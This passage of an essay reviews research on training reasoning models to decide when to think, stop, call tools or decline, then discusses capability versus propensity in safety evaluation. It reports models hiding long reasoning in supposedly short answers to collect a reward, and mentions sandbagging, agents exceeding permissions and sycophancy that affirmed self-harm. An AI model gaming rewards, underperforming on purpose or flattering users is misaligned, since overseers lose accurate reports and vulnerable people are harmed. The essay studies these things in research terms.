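2. During training, make half the sampled answers skip the reasoning and the other half open it with a word such as "Alright".
3. Score each answer as 1 if it is right, plus a bonus δ if it skipped the reasoning, minus the recorded success rate.
4. Raise or lower the probability of the answer according to its score.

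The second step matters because the original model almost never skips thinking. When the researchers ran ordinary GRPO without this step, the model never sampled a skipped answer, so it kept thinking about every problem. Under the third step, skipping earns more than thinking when *p*_short + δ is greater than *p*_long, so δ sets how much lower the success rate can be when the model skips. Training favours skipping only if *p*_short + δ also exceeds the original model's success rate.

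The table gives results for the smaller model at three penalty levels. Each cell shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that skipped the reasoning.

| Version | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, always thinking | 79.0 (0) | 80.6 (0) | 29.4 (0) | |
| Original, never thinking | 69.8 (100) | 67.2 (100) | 14.0 (100) | −80% |
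| Trained, price 0 | 84.6 (70) | 86.0 (50) | 34.8 (0.2) | −33% |
| Trained, price 0.05 | 83.1 (87) | 82.0 (77) | 31.0 (40) | −53% |
| Trained, price 0.10 | 82.5 (92) | 78.2 (90) | 26.7 (84) | −65% |

The trained model skipped thinking more often on easier tests and when the penalty for thinking was higher, as the rule predicts. With the default penalty of 0.05, it was more accurate than the original on all three tests and wrote about half as much. Of seven other methods tried on the same data, the best was RL with a length penalty, which gained 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the trained model, but shortened answers by only 25%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate correct answers in the mode that had worked better on each problem lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, so imitation did not teach the choice well.

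Choosing better when to think explains only part of the gain in accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped the reasoning on 99.6% of GSM8K problems and scored 91.0%, while the original model scored 85.1% when it skipped the reasoning on all of them. Thinking on the remaining 0.4% of problems could add at most 0.4 points, so at least 5.5 points must come from better short answers. On AIME, the smaller model trained with no penalty for thinking reasoned on almost every problem and still gained 5.4 points, which must come from better thinking. In the accuracy formula, training raised *a* in both modes while it changed *s*.

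A flat penalty for thinking is also the same for a 700-token thought as for a 10,000-token one. For the smaller original model, thinking took about 700 tokens on GSM8K and added 9.2 points, while on AIME it took about 9,900 tokens and added 15.4 points. With a flat penalty of 0.10, the gain outweighs the penalty on AIME but falls just short on GSM8K. With a penalty of 0.10 per thousand tokens, the gain outweighs it on GSM8K but falls far short on AIME. On these averages, the two penalties would teach opposite habits, though individual problems differ. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) uses a reward that adds a score for shorter output to the score for a correct answer.

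To see whether the models' choice of when to think carried over to other subjects, Zhang and colleagues tested both models on MMLU, a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% and its answers became 39% shorter, while the larger model's accuracy stayed at about 63.5% and its answers became 32% shorter. Each model skipped the reasoning on only about 16% of questions. Unless those questions would have led to unusually long reasoning, skipping it accounts for less than half of the saving, and the rest came from shorter reasoning on the other questions.

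### A separate signal for the choice

In the same month, *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a model to choose between a long and a short answer by starting with a control token that names the type. The researchers first fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on pairs of answers to the same questions, each beginning with its control token. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long answers and a small mathematics model wrote the short ones. After this stage, the model was about equally likely to produce either type. They then trained it with RL, giving a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long one and −1 for a wrong answer of either type.

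This reward implies a slightly different rule. The average reward is *p*_long(2 − γ) − 1 for thinking and 2*p*_short − 1 for answering briefly, so the model should think when *p*_long − *p*_short exceeds γ*p*_long / 2. The penalty for thinking applies only when the answer is correct. If γ is 0.2 and thinking raises success from 0% to 2%, the gain of 0.02 exceeds the threshold of 0.002, so the model should think. Under AdaptThink's threshold of 0.05, it should answer briefly. This may help explain why Thinkless thought about every AIME problem while the smaller AdaptThink model skipped thinking on 40% of them.

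Ordinary GRPO failed here too, but in the opposite direction. The usual formula divides the update for each answer by its length, so the control token at the start of a 5,000-token answer gets an update one-tenth as large as one at the start of a 500-token answer. Within 120 training steps, fewer than 10 long answers remained among the samples. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse in *AdaThinking-E*, where a model trained on questions about documents soon stopped thinking on every question.

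Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a constant weight of 1/1,000 and averaging the update over the rest of the answer separately. The share of long answers rose at first, because they were more accurate, then fell as short answers improved. They attribute the improvement both to the model getting better at short answers and to its keeping them for easier problems. When they raised the weight to 0.5, the model settled its choices much sooner. They warn that if updates are too fast, the model can commit to long reasoning on a problem before practice has made its short answers good enough. Early choices therefore affect which skills get practice, as expected from the push proportional to *s*ₖ.

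Fang and colleagues also compared Thinkless with *routers*, which send each problem either to the reasoning model or to an ordinary one. One router chose at random, and the other used a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test | Always thinking | Random router | Difficulty router | Thinkless |
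|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5 (1,919) | 82.1 (1,086) | 85.9 (563) | 84.2 (624) |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8 (3,029) | 92.1 (1,736) | 92.5 (795) | 94.6 (1,144) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1 (5,675) | 76.1 (3,096) | 79.5 (2,748) | 81.8 (2,555) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0 (18,063) | 14.7 (8,093) | 16.7 (9,296) | 27.3 (7,099) |

The difficulty router did best on school problems, sending only 2% of them to the reasoning model. It did badly on the olympiad-level AIME because it sent more than half of the problems to the ordinary model. A router that reads only the question has no information about what the reasoning model can solve, whereas RL bases the choice on the model's own successes. Compared with always thinking, Thinkless saved tokens on every test but scored 4.2 points lower on MATH-500. All four tests, like the RL data, are in mathematics, so they don't measure transfer to other subjects.

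### Reasoning hidden in the short answers

A model rewarded for skipping its reasoning can collect the reward without skipping it, by writing the marker that ends the reasoning and then reasoning at length in what should be the solution. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found an extreme case in AutoThink, another method from 2025. After its first stage of training, AutoThink's "non-thinking" answers to AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking answers.

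RL may push models towards thinking even without a bonus. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measured how closely sampled answers resembled a model's thinking mode. Among answers to the same question, those that GRPO reinforced were closer to thinking mode than those it penalised. A single training update on only the reinforced answers moved the model towards thinking, and so did an update on only the penalised ones.

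AdaptThink limits the length of answers given without thinking, but it uses the same limit for every problem. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each problem, at twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after thinking. A non-thinking answer that exceeds the limit scores −2, even if it is correct. Within the limit, a non-thinking answer scores 2 if right and −1 if wrong. Thinking answers score 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

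On easy problems, these rewards can favor skipping thinking even when it makes the model much less accurate. Answering briefly earns 3*p*_short − 1 on average and thinking earns *p*_long. If thinking would raise the success rate from 70% to 97%, the model earns more by skipping it (1.10 against 0.97). The cost rule with a penalty of 0.10 would favor thinking here.

Gan and colleagues tested their method, TNT, against released versions of the earlier models, all built on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

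| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Tokens per non-thinking answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0 | 12,736 | |
| Thinkless | 36.1 | 8,373 | 402 |
| AdaptThink, price 0 | 39.6 | 7,356 | 3,246 |
| AdaptThink, price 0.05 | 36.1 | 5,104 | 2,281 |
| TNT | 41.0 | 5,893 | 837 |

TNT gained four points and used 54% fewer tokens than the original. Gan and colleagues put the saving at 46.2%, which appears to be the share of tokens that remained. TNT's non-thinking answers were much shorter than AdaptThink's, so the separate limits seem to have curbed hidden reasoning. But on AIME 2024, TNT skipped reasoning in only 1.7% of answers and still halved token use, so the saving there came from shorter thinking, perhaps because training cut off answers at 16,000 tokens and the original model often ran on. Gan and colleagues report that TNT still had the best trade-off between accuracy and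 length outside mathematics.

### Whether to think, and for how long

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, separated these two decisions. As in AdaptThink, half the sampled answers skip the reasoning. A right answer that skips it earns the full bonus, and a right answer that includes it earns the bonus multiplied by

exp(−tokens written × *r* / usual number of tokens)

where *r* is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on that problem. If the original always solves the problem, an answer of the usual length keeps 41% of the bonus. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same answer keeps 91%. The model therefore loses more by reasoning at length on a problem it finds easy.

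On MATH-500, the trained model thought in about 20% of its answers to the easiest problems and more than 70% of those to the hardest, which is good evidence that it can tell easy problems from hard ones. The next table shows, for two other tests, the percentage of problems for which at least one of three answers was correct, with average tokens in brackets. "Ordinary RL" is DeepScaleR-Preview, which another team trained on the same 40,000 problems without letting it choose whether to think.

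| Version | GSM-Plus (altered school problems) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 (590) | 46.0 (14,195) |
| Ordinary RL | 85.4 (1,358) | 58.0 (8,473) |
| When2Think, thinking only | 86.8 (1,652) | 57.3 (10,046) |
| When2Think | 85.7 (1,052) | 56.0 (10,236) |

When2Think gained 10 points on AIME while using 28% fewer tokens, but it thought about every AIME problem, so choosing between modes did not contribute to the gain. Ordinary RL did at least as well with fewer tokens. The version trained only to think was also about as accurate, and Shim and colleagues conclude that learning to skip thinking mainly improves efficiency. On GSM-Plus, adding the choice cut token use by 36% and lowered accuracy by about one point. This is probably the fairest estimate here of the choice's effect, because it compares two versions of the same training.

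Shim and colleagues also re-tested AdaptThink on AIME, where it used 59% fewer tokens than the original model and was 1.3 points less accurate. Gan and colleagues found a similar saving and an average loss of 0.9 points. Both groups were testing a rival's method, but they agree that the saving is real and that the gain in accuracy depends on the conditions.

### Would a plain instruction have done as well?

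The obvious alternative to this training is to tell the model in the prompt to think only when a problem needs it. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an instruction, and the main comparisons for TNT and When2Think don't include one either. The routers in the Thinkless study come closest, and their results suggest that an instruction might be enough for school problems but not for contest problems. This is a guess, though, because an instruction would leave the choice to the reasoning model itself instead of a router.

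Some released models take instructions about thinking, but only to switch it on or off. Wang and colleagues describe how users of Llama-Nemotron do this with a fixed phrase in the prompt. Qwen3 also has thinking and non-thinking modes. In both cases the user sets the mode, so the switch doesn't show whether the model could decide for itself when to think.

### Thinking in the middle of a reply

A model that chooses a mode at the start can't return to reasoning if something doubtful comes up later. Das (2026), in *TIME*, used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL to train Qwen3 models to write short bursts of reasoning anywhere in a reply. Three stages of artificial dialogues taught the format, and a fourth used only 128 dialogues with very different topics and styles. The only thing these 128 had in common was that reasoning appeared where the context called for it. Many of the cues for reasoning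 concern time. For instance, if a user returns after a night's silence, earlier advice about that night's deadline may be out of date.

Das tested the models on 77 dialogue scenarios with timestamps, ten times each, and had another language model judge whether each reply met a stated objective. For the 32-billion-parameter model the results were:

| | Score (%) | Reasoning tokens | Replies with reasoning (%) |
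|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | 31.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 37.4 | 911 | 99 |
| TIME | 64.8 | 84 | 81 |

Three quarters of TIME's bursts of reasoning came in the middle of a reply, whereas ordinary Qwen3 always reasoned at the start. The same training taught the models to read timestamps and revise assumptions after a time gap, so the higher score reflects both better choices about when to think and new knowledge of what to look for. Part of the difference also comes from faulty output, such as endless repetition, which affected 18% of the thinking baseline's replies and 4% of TIME's.

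The results hint that the placement of reasoning matters. After the third stage, which taught restraint, the model reasoned in fewer replies and its score fell from 56.9% to 52.1%. The score rose to 64.8% after the fourth stage, although the model reasoned in still fewer replies. Some of the gains extended to kinds of cue that Das had kept out of the training data. The model became much better at noticing when time in a conversation ran backwards or otherwise abnormally. Das did not test mathematics, programming or tool use, and he compared TIME with Qwen3's two modes, not with Qwen3 instructed to pay attention to time.

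### Learning when to stop

Thinking models often check their work needlessly, so it is also worth training them to decide when to stop. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, did this for *latent reasoning*, where a model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of writing words. Most such models take a fixed number of steps, but theirs has a small classifier that signals after each step whether to continue.

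The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B on an enlarged set of school problems. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers. If all are right, RL slightly favours the shorter ones. If only some are right, the researchers assume the problem is hard, and RL favours the longer right answers.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 57.1 | 28.5 |
| No reasoning | 26.5 | 0 |
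| Latent, six steps | 49.7 | 8 |
| Same, after RL | 50.1 | 3.8 |
| Latent, variable steps | 51.4 | 10.3 |
| Same, after RL | 48.1 | 3.9 |

The six-step model cut its reasoning tokens by 53% without losing accuracy, while the variable model cut them by 62% but lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Two of the tokens only mark the start and end of the reasoning, so the six-step model went from six latent steps to fewer than two on average. It took more steps on problems it got wrong, which suggests that it reasoned for longer on harder ones. But neither model ever reasoned for longer than its maximum before RL, despite the reward for longer reasoning.

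Ning and colleagues did not compare their model with one that always takes two steps, so the saving could mean that six steps were too many for nearly every problem. They mention that an earlier team tried a stopping classifier and found that a constant length worked about as well. Ning and colleagues also used only one model and one set of problems, so it is unknown whether the stopping rule would work with other models or problems.

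### Calling a tool and declining to answer

The same rule applies to tool calls. If a model multiplies two seven-digit numbers correctly 5% of the time and a calculator raises that to 99%, a call is worth making despite a penalty of 0.10. A call isn't worth the penalty for 12 times 3, which the model can reliably compute itself. A model trained on this rule must learn to judge when its arithmetic is unreliable. It must also write a valid call, which is an execution skill.

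*Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make a related choice, whether to think before calling a tool. After supervised fine-tuning, the model thought about half the time, and at length. After DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it thought every time. When Ada-RS filtered the samples before training, using a reward that includes efficiency, the model thought far less often and its calls stayed accurate. This result doesn't show whether the model knows when a tool is needed.

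Teaching a model when to decline to answer requires a different reward. When a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, as in most of the RL described so far, a guess never scores worse than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points and declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

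Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and it gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If it answers everything, it scores 60 − 40 = 20. If it learns to decline 30 of the 40 questions it would get wrong, along with 5 it would get right, it scores 55 − 10 = 45, although its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 55%. If it declines 35 questions at random, it gets 39 right and 26 wrong on average and scores 13. Declining more often lowers this model's score unless it learns which questions to decline.

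## Whether a learned selection policy is itself a capability

In the last example, a model's score rises from 20 to 45 when it learns which questions to decline, although it knows no more than before. Whether it has gained a capability or only a new habit affects how we describe much of what RL does. It also affects how we test for it, because safety evaluators measure capabilities and tendencies in different ways. Both views have good arguments, which conflict less once we split the selection policy into discrimination and readiness.

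### Choosing as a skill

Choosing a method has several marks of a skill. It can go right or wrong, it improves with practice, it can carry over to new problems, and it raises what a system achieves without help.

In his account of knowing how, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated skills from mere habits (*The Concept of Mind*, 1949). He held that people act skillfully if they are ready to notice and correct their lapses, to repeat what worked and to learn from the example of others. Drill produces habits, which run the same way each time. By this standard, a student who checks her sums only when a teacher tells her to has an incomplete skill.

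In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) objects that Ryle conflated two senses of the phrase, one that explains how a person performs well without paying attention and one that explains why a performance goes wrong. Hertzberg argues that separating the two dissolves the division between skill and habit. If automatic choices can be skilled, we can judge a language model's skill in using "wait" by whether it writes the word in the right places, without having to show that it deliberates first.

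The best evidence that people learn to choose strategies well comes from psychology. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths propose that people value a strategy at its expected reward on a problem minus the value of the time it takes, and learn to predict both from visible features of the problem. Several older theories held that people learn only which strategy works best on average. Models approximate a rule similar to the one Lieder and Griffiths propose when developers penalize them for thinking longer.

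To compare the theories, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods for sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, while merge sort is quicker for long lists in nearly reverse order. During practice, the computer accepted only correct moves, so nobody could carry out a method badly. The participants then saw new lists and said which method they would use for each.

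Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was the better method, but for 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones, where it was worse. The long lists had 49 to 64 numbers and no practice list had more than 32, so something the participants learned carried over to longer lists. A learner who tracked only averages would have done badly, because cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists. The experiment isolates choice more cleanly than any of the RL studies, since the computer held execution fixed.

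However, two of the marks of a skill, a large gain in achievement and transfer to new tasks, are weaker evidence than they look, because a plain tendency can produce both. In the parity experiment, RL raised the small models from guessing to correct answers by making them use the long method everywhere, which took no skill in choosing. Tendencies can transfer to new tasks too. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, pushed six families of language models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion, and found that the strength of a trait on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. A mere tendency doesn't make a model better at telling one case from another, so that improvement is stronger evidence of a skill.

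### Choosing as the direction of other skills

The opposing argument is that a selection policy adds no new procedure. A model that checks its work when a user asks and a model that checks unprompted may be equally good at checking. If one sentence in the prompt makes the first model behave like the second, training changed only the model's default behavior. Evaluators already treat much of a model's situation as separate from the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists the sampling temperature, the available tools and the token budget among the background conditions of a test.

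The argument can be made more precise with an old idea in philosophy, the conditional account of ability, on which someone can do a thing if she would do it were she to try. For a language model, "trying" needs a meaning that doesn't assume intentions. One option is to say that a model is trying to add if its answer changes when we change one of the numbers and stays the same when we reword the question. It *can* add if, under some prompt and settings, it reliably gets the sum right whenever it is trying in this sense. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech then changes how often it tries to write such text and leaves what it could write mostly unchanged. Training it to check more often looks like the same sort of change.

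But whether the selection policy is part of an ability depends on how we describe the act. If the act is "check this step", the policy determines only whether the model tries, so it falls outside the ability. If the act is "find the errors in this solution", a model that checks the sound steps and skips the faulty ones has tried and failed, so choosing which steps to check is part of the ability. Neither description is more correct than the other, and the conditional account can't settle which to use because it applies only after we have chosen one.

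The argument from instructions also has a limit, because an instruction can replace a policy of checking more often but not the ability to find where a check is needed. A model can easily follow "Check every step," but to follow "Check only the steps that are wrong," it must already be able to tell which steps are wrong. A prompt that names the faulty step would help, but then the person who wrote it has found the error for the model.

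Recent definitions in machine learning don't settle the matter either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a model as capable of a task when its chance of success passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the first section that improved from 60% to 84% only by choosing the better method would have gained a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so an improvement from better choices would count there too. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a still broader definition, which covers any measurable behaviour that a model shows consistently across similar questions and prompts. Always opening an answer with "Alright" could qualify. These definitions suit the purposes of the papers that use them, but the widest would count every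 stable tendency as a capability, so it couldn't be used to distinguish the two.

### Splitting the policy in two

Signal detection theory could help separate the part of a selection policy that resembles a capability from the part that resembles a propensity. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint light, where an observer can report more of the lights by seeing better or just by saying "yes" more often. The theory has a separate statistic for each. Kou and colleagues used both to describe when OLMo-3 writes "wait", but using them to tell capability from propensity goes a step further and isn't an established method.

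Take checking as the skill. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong steps that the model checks, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right steps that it checks. Let *z* turn a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. Then

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

readiness: *c* = −(*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)) / 2

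As in the OLMo-3 measurements, a lower *c* means greater readiness.

Suppose a model checks 80% of wrong steps and 20% of right ones, so its *d′* is 1.68 and its *c* is 0. After RL, it checks 95% of wrong steps and 45% of right ones. Nearly all the change is in its readiness to check, because *d′* has risen only to 1.77 while *c* has fallen to −0.76. If *d′* had stayed at 1.68 and only *c* had moved, the model would check about 95% of wrong steps and 47% of right ones, which is almost the same result. Reporting only the rise from 80% to 95% would therefore exaggerate how much better the model had become at detecting its errors.

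The clock experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is the opposite case. RL taught their mixed model to match the method to the problem, which raised the model's *d′* from near zero to a high value.

Increasing discrimination has a different value from increasing readiness. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, two of them wrong, and checking a wrong step always catches the error. Suppose also that each check takes one unit of effort. The table gives the value of the errors caught minus the effort spent on all checks, for three models and three values of a caught error.

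| Model (wrong steps checked, right steps checked) | *d′* | *c* | Error worth 5 | Error worth 20 | Error worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL (80%, 20%) | 1.68 | 0 | 2.8 | 26.8 | 74.8 |
| After RL (95%, 45%) | 1.77 | −0.76 | −0.5 | 28.0 | 85.0 |
| Better discrimination (95%, 20%) | 2.49 | −0.40 | 4.0 | 32.5 | 89.5 |

The third model is the best of the three, however many checks catching an error is worth. In general, raising *d′* while *c* stays fixed raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate, so it helps whenever catching an error is worth more than a check. The model that RL made readier to check is better than the original when catching an error is worth 50 checks and worse when it is worth 5. With these numbers, the two do equally well when it is worth 16.

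Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use this difference to tell capabilities from propensities. In their model, the chance of success rises steadily with a capability θ and follows σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* sets how steep the curve is. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves:

σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

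They then rescale the product, which is high only when θ lies in an "ideal band" between the lower limit *b*ₗ and the upper limit *b*ᵤ. Suppose a model that favours red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red will make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can favour red much more strongly and still choose correctly. One of the four propensities they test is the tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer, which is a readiness in the sense used here.

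By this criterion, discrimination behaves like a capability and readiness like a propensity. Both sides have a case because the arguments for calling a selection policy a capability rest mainly on examples of discrimination, such as the sorting experiment, while the arguments against rest on examples of readiness, such as a model checking more often when told to.

### When readiness follows the price

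The hardest case for this division is a model whose readiness is exactly right. If a wrong step is worth *B* checks and there are nine right steps for every wrong one, the best criterion is

*c** = ln(9 / (*B* − 1)) / *d′*

For a model with a *d′* of 1.68, this gives a best *c* of 0.48 when an error is worth 5 checks, −0.44 when it is worth 20 and −1.01 when it is worth 50. Suppose RL with a penalty for tokens moves this model's *c* from 0 to −0.44 when an error is worth 20 checks. The model has reached the best value through practice and now scores higher, which looks a good deal like learning a skill.

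Whether a learned selection policy is a capability depends on whether it adjusts when rewards or penalties change. If *c* stays at −0.44 when the penalty for errors falls, the model has only a tendency that suited its training. AdaptThink, which gives a model a bonus for skipping its reasoning, works much like this. Its developers trained a separate model for each bonus size, so the adjustment happened in training and each finished model had one setting.

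People can adjust how they make decisions on the spot. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 1988 experiment in which John Payne and colleagues asked people to choose between gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. Under time pressure, people paid more attention to the most probable outcome and less to the rest, which saves time. They did so even though the experiment mixed different kinds of problems and gave no feedback on their choices.

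Lieder and Griffiths then ran their own experiment, in which they changed how worthwhile it was to think. In a simulated casino, participants first played high-stakes games alongside low-stakes games that were hardly worth thinking about. The high-stakes games then disappeared, leaving the low-stakes games as the only chance to win points. Over three blocks of two and a half minutes, the 144 participants in the analysis went from inspecting about 5.0 pieces of information per low-stakes game to 6.4. They inspected slightly less in the games that could only lose them points, so the increase was limited to games where thinking could win points.

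The best threshold for using a skill depends on how serious errors are relative to the time spent avoiding them, and a system always does better by getting closer to that threshold. The ability to adjust the threshold as this tradeoff changes therefore passes the test for a capability, while the threshold at any given moment remains a propensity. For example, a model that checks its work a great deal has a propensity to check, but it also has a capability if it checks a great deal when a user says errors are serious and little when the user says time is short.

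The split between discrimination and readiness depends on how we define a signal, so it could seem arbitrary. Suppose we defined a signal as "a step worth checking under the current penalty for checking" instead of "a wrong step". Changing the penalty would then turn some signals into non-signals, and a model that adjusted to the change would show higher discrimination instead of a different readiness. We can avoid this by defining signals by facts that don't depend on the penalty, such as whether a step is wrong, and fixing the definition before measuring anything.

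### Three tests for sorting real cases

The first test is to give the earlier model a general instruction to use the skill, such as "check your work more often", without revealing where the errors are. Varying the strength of the instruction should produce a range of hit and false-alarm rates. If the trained model's rates lie on the same curve, training changed only how readily it uses the skill, but if it has more hits at the same false-alarm rate, it has become better at telling when the skill is needed.

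In the worked example, suppose instructions get the model from before RL to check 95% of wrong steps. If its *d′* stays at 1.68, it will also check about 48% of right steps, only slightly more than the trained model's 45%. The OLMo-3 measurements imply a larger gap. If an instruction got the earlier model to write "wait" after 73.7% of faulty openings, as the trained model does, without improving its discrimination, it would also write "wait" after about 45% of correct openings, compared with the trained model's 25.4%. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, but it needs only a prompt and the planted errors that Kou and colleagues already used.

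*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a similar design for models that handle both images and text. It compares a model's performance when it works alone, when it receives the correct results of the earlier steps, and when it receives false ones. In a test of choice, the false condition would tell the model to check sound steps or use the less suitable method. A model that discriminates well but follows the bad advice would do worse than one that can ignore it.

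Another test is to tell the model when to use a skill. In the clock experiment, this could be one sentence instructing it to work backwards whenever the prompt hides the starting number. If that sentence matched the effect of RL, it would show that the model could already recognise the two kinds of problem and only needed to learn which method suits each. RL would still have taught it this, but the same knowledge would be easy to supply in a prompt. If the instruction failed, the result would be less conclusive. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if it takes training, but a poor prompt can make a latent capability look absent.

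The second test is to change the penalty for using the skill. An evaluator could tell the same trained model that it will lose a tenth of a point for each extra step, then that extra steps carry no penalty, and measure the hit and false-alarm rates each time. If the rates don't move, readiness is a fixed habit. If they move together and *d′* stays about the same, the model can adjust its readiness to the penalty. If *d′* drops when steps are penalized, that would mean the model's choices depend on reasoning it no longer writes, and its discrimination would be a capability only when it has room to think. Evaluators also need this test or the first one for a model that almost never uses a skill, because they can't estimate *d′* reliably from a hit rate near zero.

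The third test is to move the model to a new domain and measure both statistics again. The AdaptThink models skipped their reasoning on about 16% of questions outside mathematics, but that frequency alone doesn't show whether they skipped the right ones. If *d′* stays above the earlier model's in the new domain, training taught a general way of telling cases apart. If *d′* falls back while readiness carries over, only the habit has transferred, not the judgement. The judgement would still count as a capability in the original domain, just as a doctor can know when a knee needs a scan without knowing when a headache does.

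All three tests need many cases where the right choice is known. In the worked example, with 200 wrong and 200 right steps before and after RL, the standard error on the change in *d′* would be about 0.22, more than twice the change itself. Detecting a rise from 1.68 to 1.77 with reasonable confidence would take more than 5,000 steps of each kind, but 200 of each are plenty to detect the change in readiness.

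## Capability and propensity in safety assessment

Safety evaluators test capability and propensity in different ways, and learning when to use skills matters to both. A model that gets better at choosing the right skill at the right moment can achieve more without help, and training may also make it more likely to do things nobody asked for.

### How official documents draw the line

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked developers to assess a new model's capability and propensity to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed measuring propensity with "alignment evaluations", which check whether a model seeks power, resists being shut down or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. They left out harm that a model causes by doing an important job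 badly.

A propensity in this sense is a tendency to do harm, so a habit of checking one's arithmetic would not count as one. Knowing when to use a skill falls under capability instead. In the list of nine dangerous capabilities, cyber-offence includes making effective decisions after breaking into a system, and long-horizon planning includes adapting a plan sensibly when unexpected obstacles appear. A model that had mastered every technique but chose badly among them would fall short on both.

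The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes propensities as "how often and why" AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. Counting how often a system does this does not explain why. One agent may exceed its permissions because it misread them, and another because they stood in the way of its task. The two may do so at the same rate, but they need different remedies.

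The European Union's notion of propensity is wider. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can deal with systemic risks under the EU AI Act. Following the Code is voluntary because developers can show compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules.

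According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code's chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. Besides a model's capabilities, they must consider its propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. BCLP, a law firm, lists other propensities from the chapter's appendix, including misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability".

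The last of these matters most for learned timing. The model in the first section that chose between two methods by coin toss solved 60% of its problems, and choosing better between them, with no other change, raised that to 84%. Under the European wording, training had reduced a propensity to perform unreliably. Under the wording of Shevlane and colleagues, a model that makes better decisions during a task has gained a capability. The classification makes little difference under the Code, which covers both, but a rule that set thresholds only for capabilities would miss an improvement that evaluators had classified as a change in propensity.

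### Making the model try, and leaving it to choose

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) counts a model as capable of something when it would usually succeed "if it tried", barring unfavourable conditions. A capability test therefore has to make the model try. Evaluators state the task, supply tools, experiment with prompts and record the best performance they get. Bengio and colleagues describe evaluators who also test "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual refusals, or who slightly alter a model's weights or activations. The result is still a lower bound, since a better prompt might have improved it. A model might also underperform because it is being tested, which evaluators call sandbagging.

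In a propensity test, evaluators put the model in situations where it can choose between at least two courses of action and count how often it takes each. The count depends on the situations as well as on the model, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 incidents over a million similar tasks. Evaluators may also fail to think of a situation that would reveal the bad behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly failed to reveal that its GPT-4o model had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

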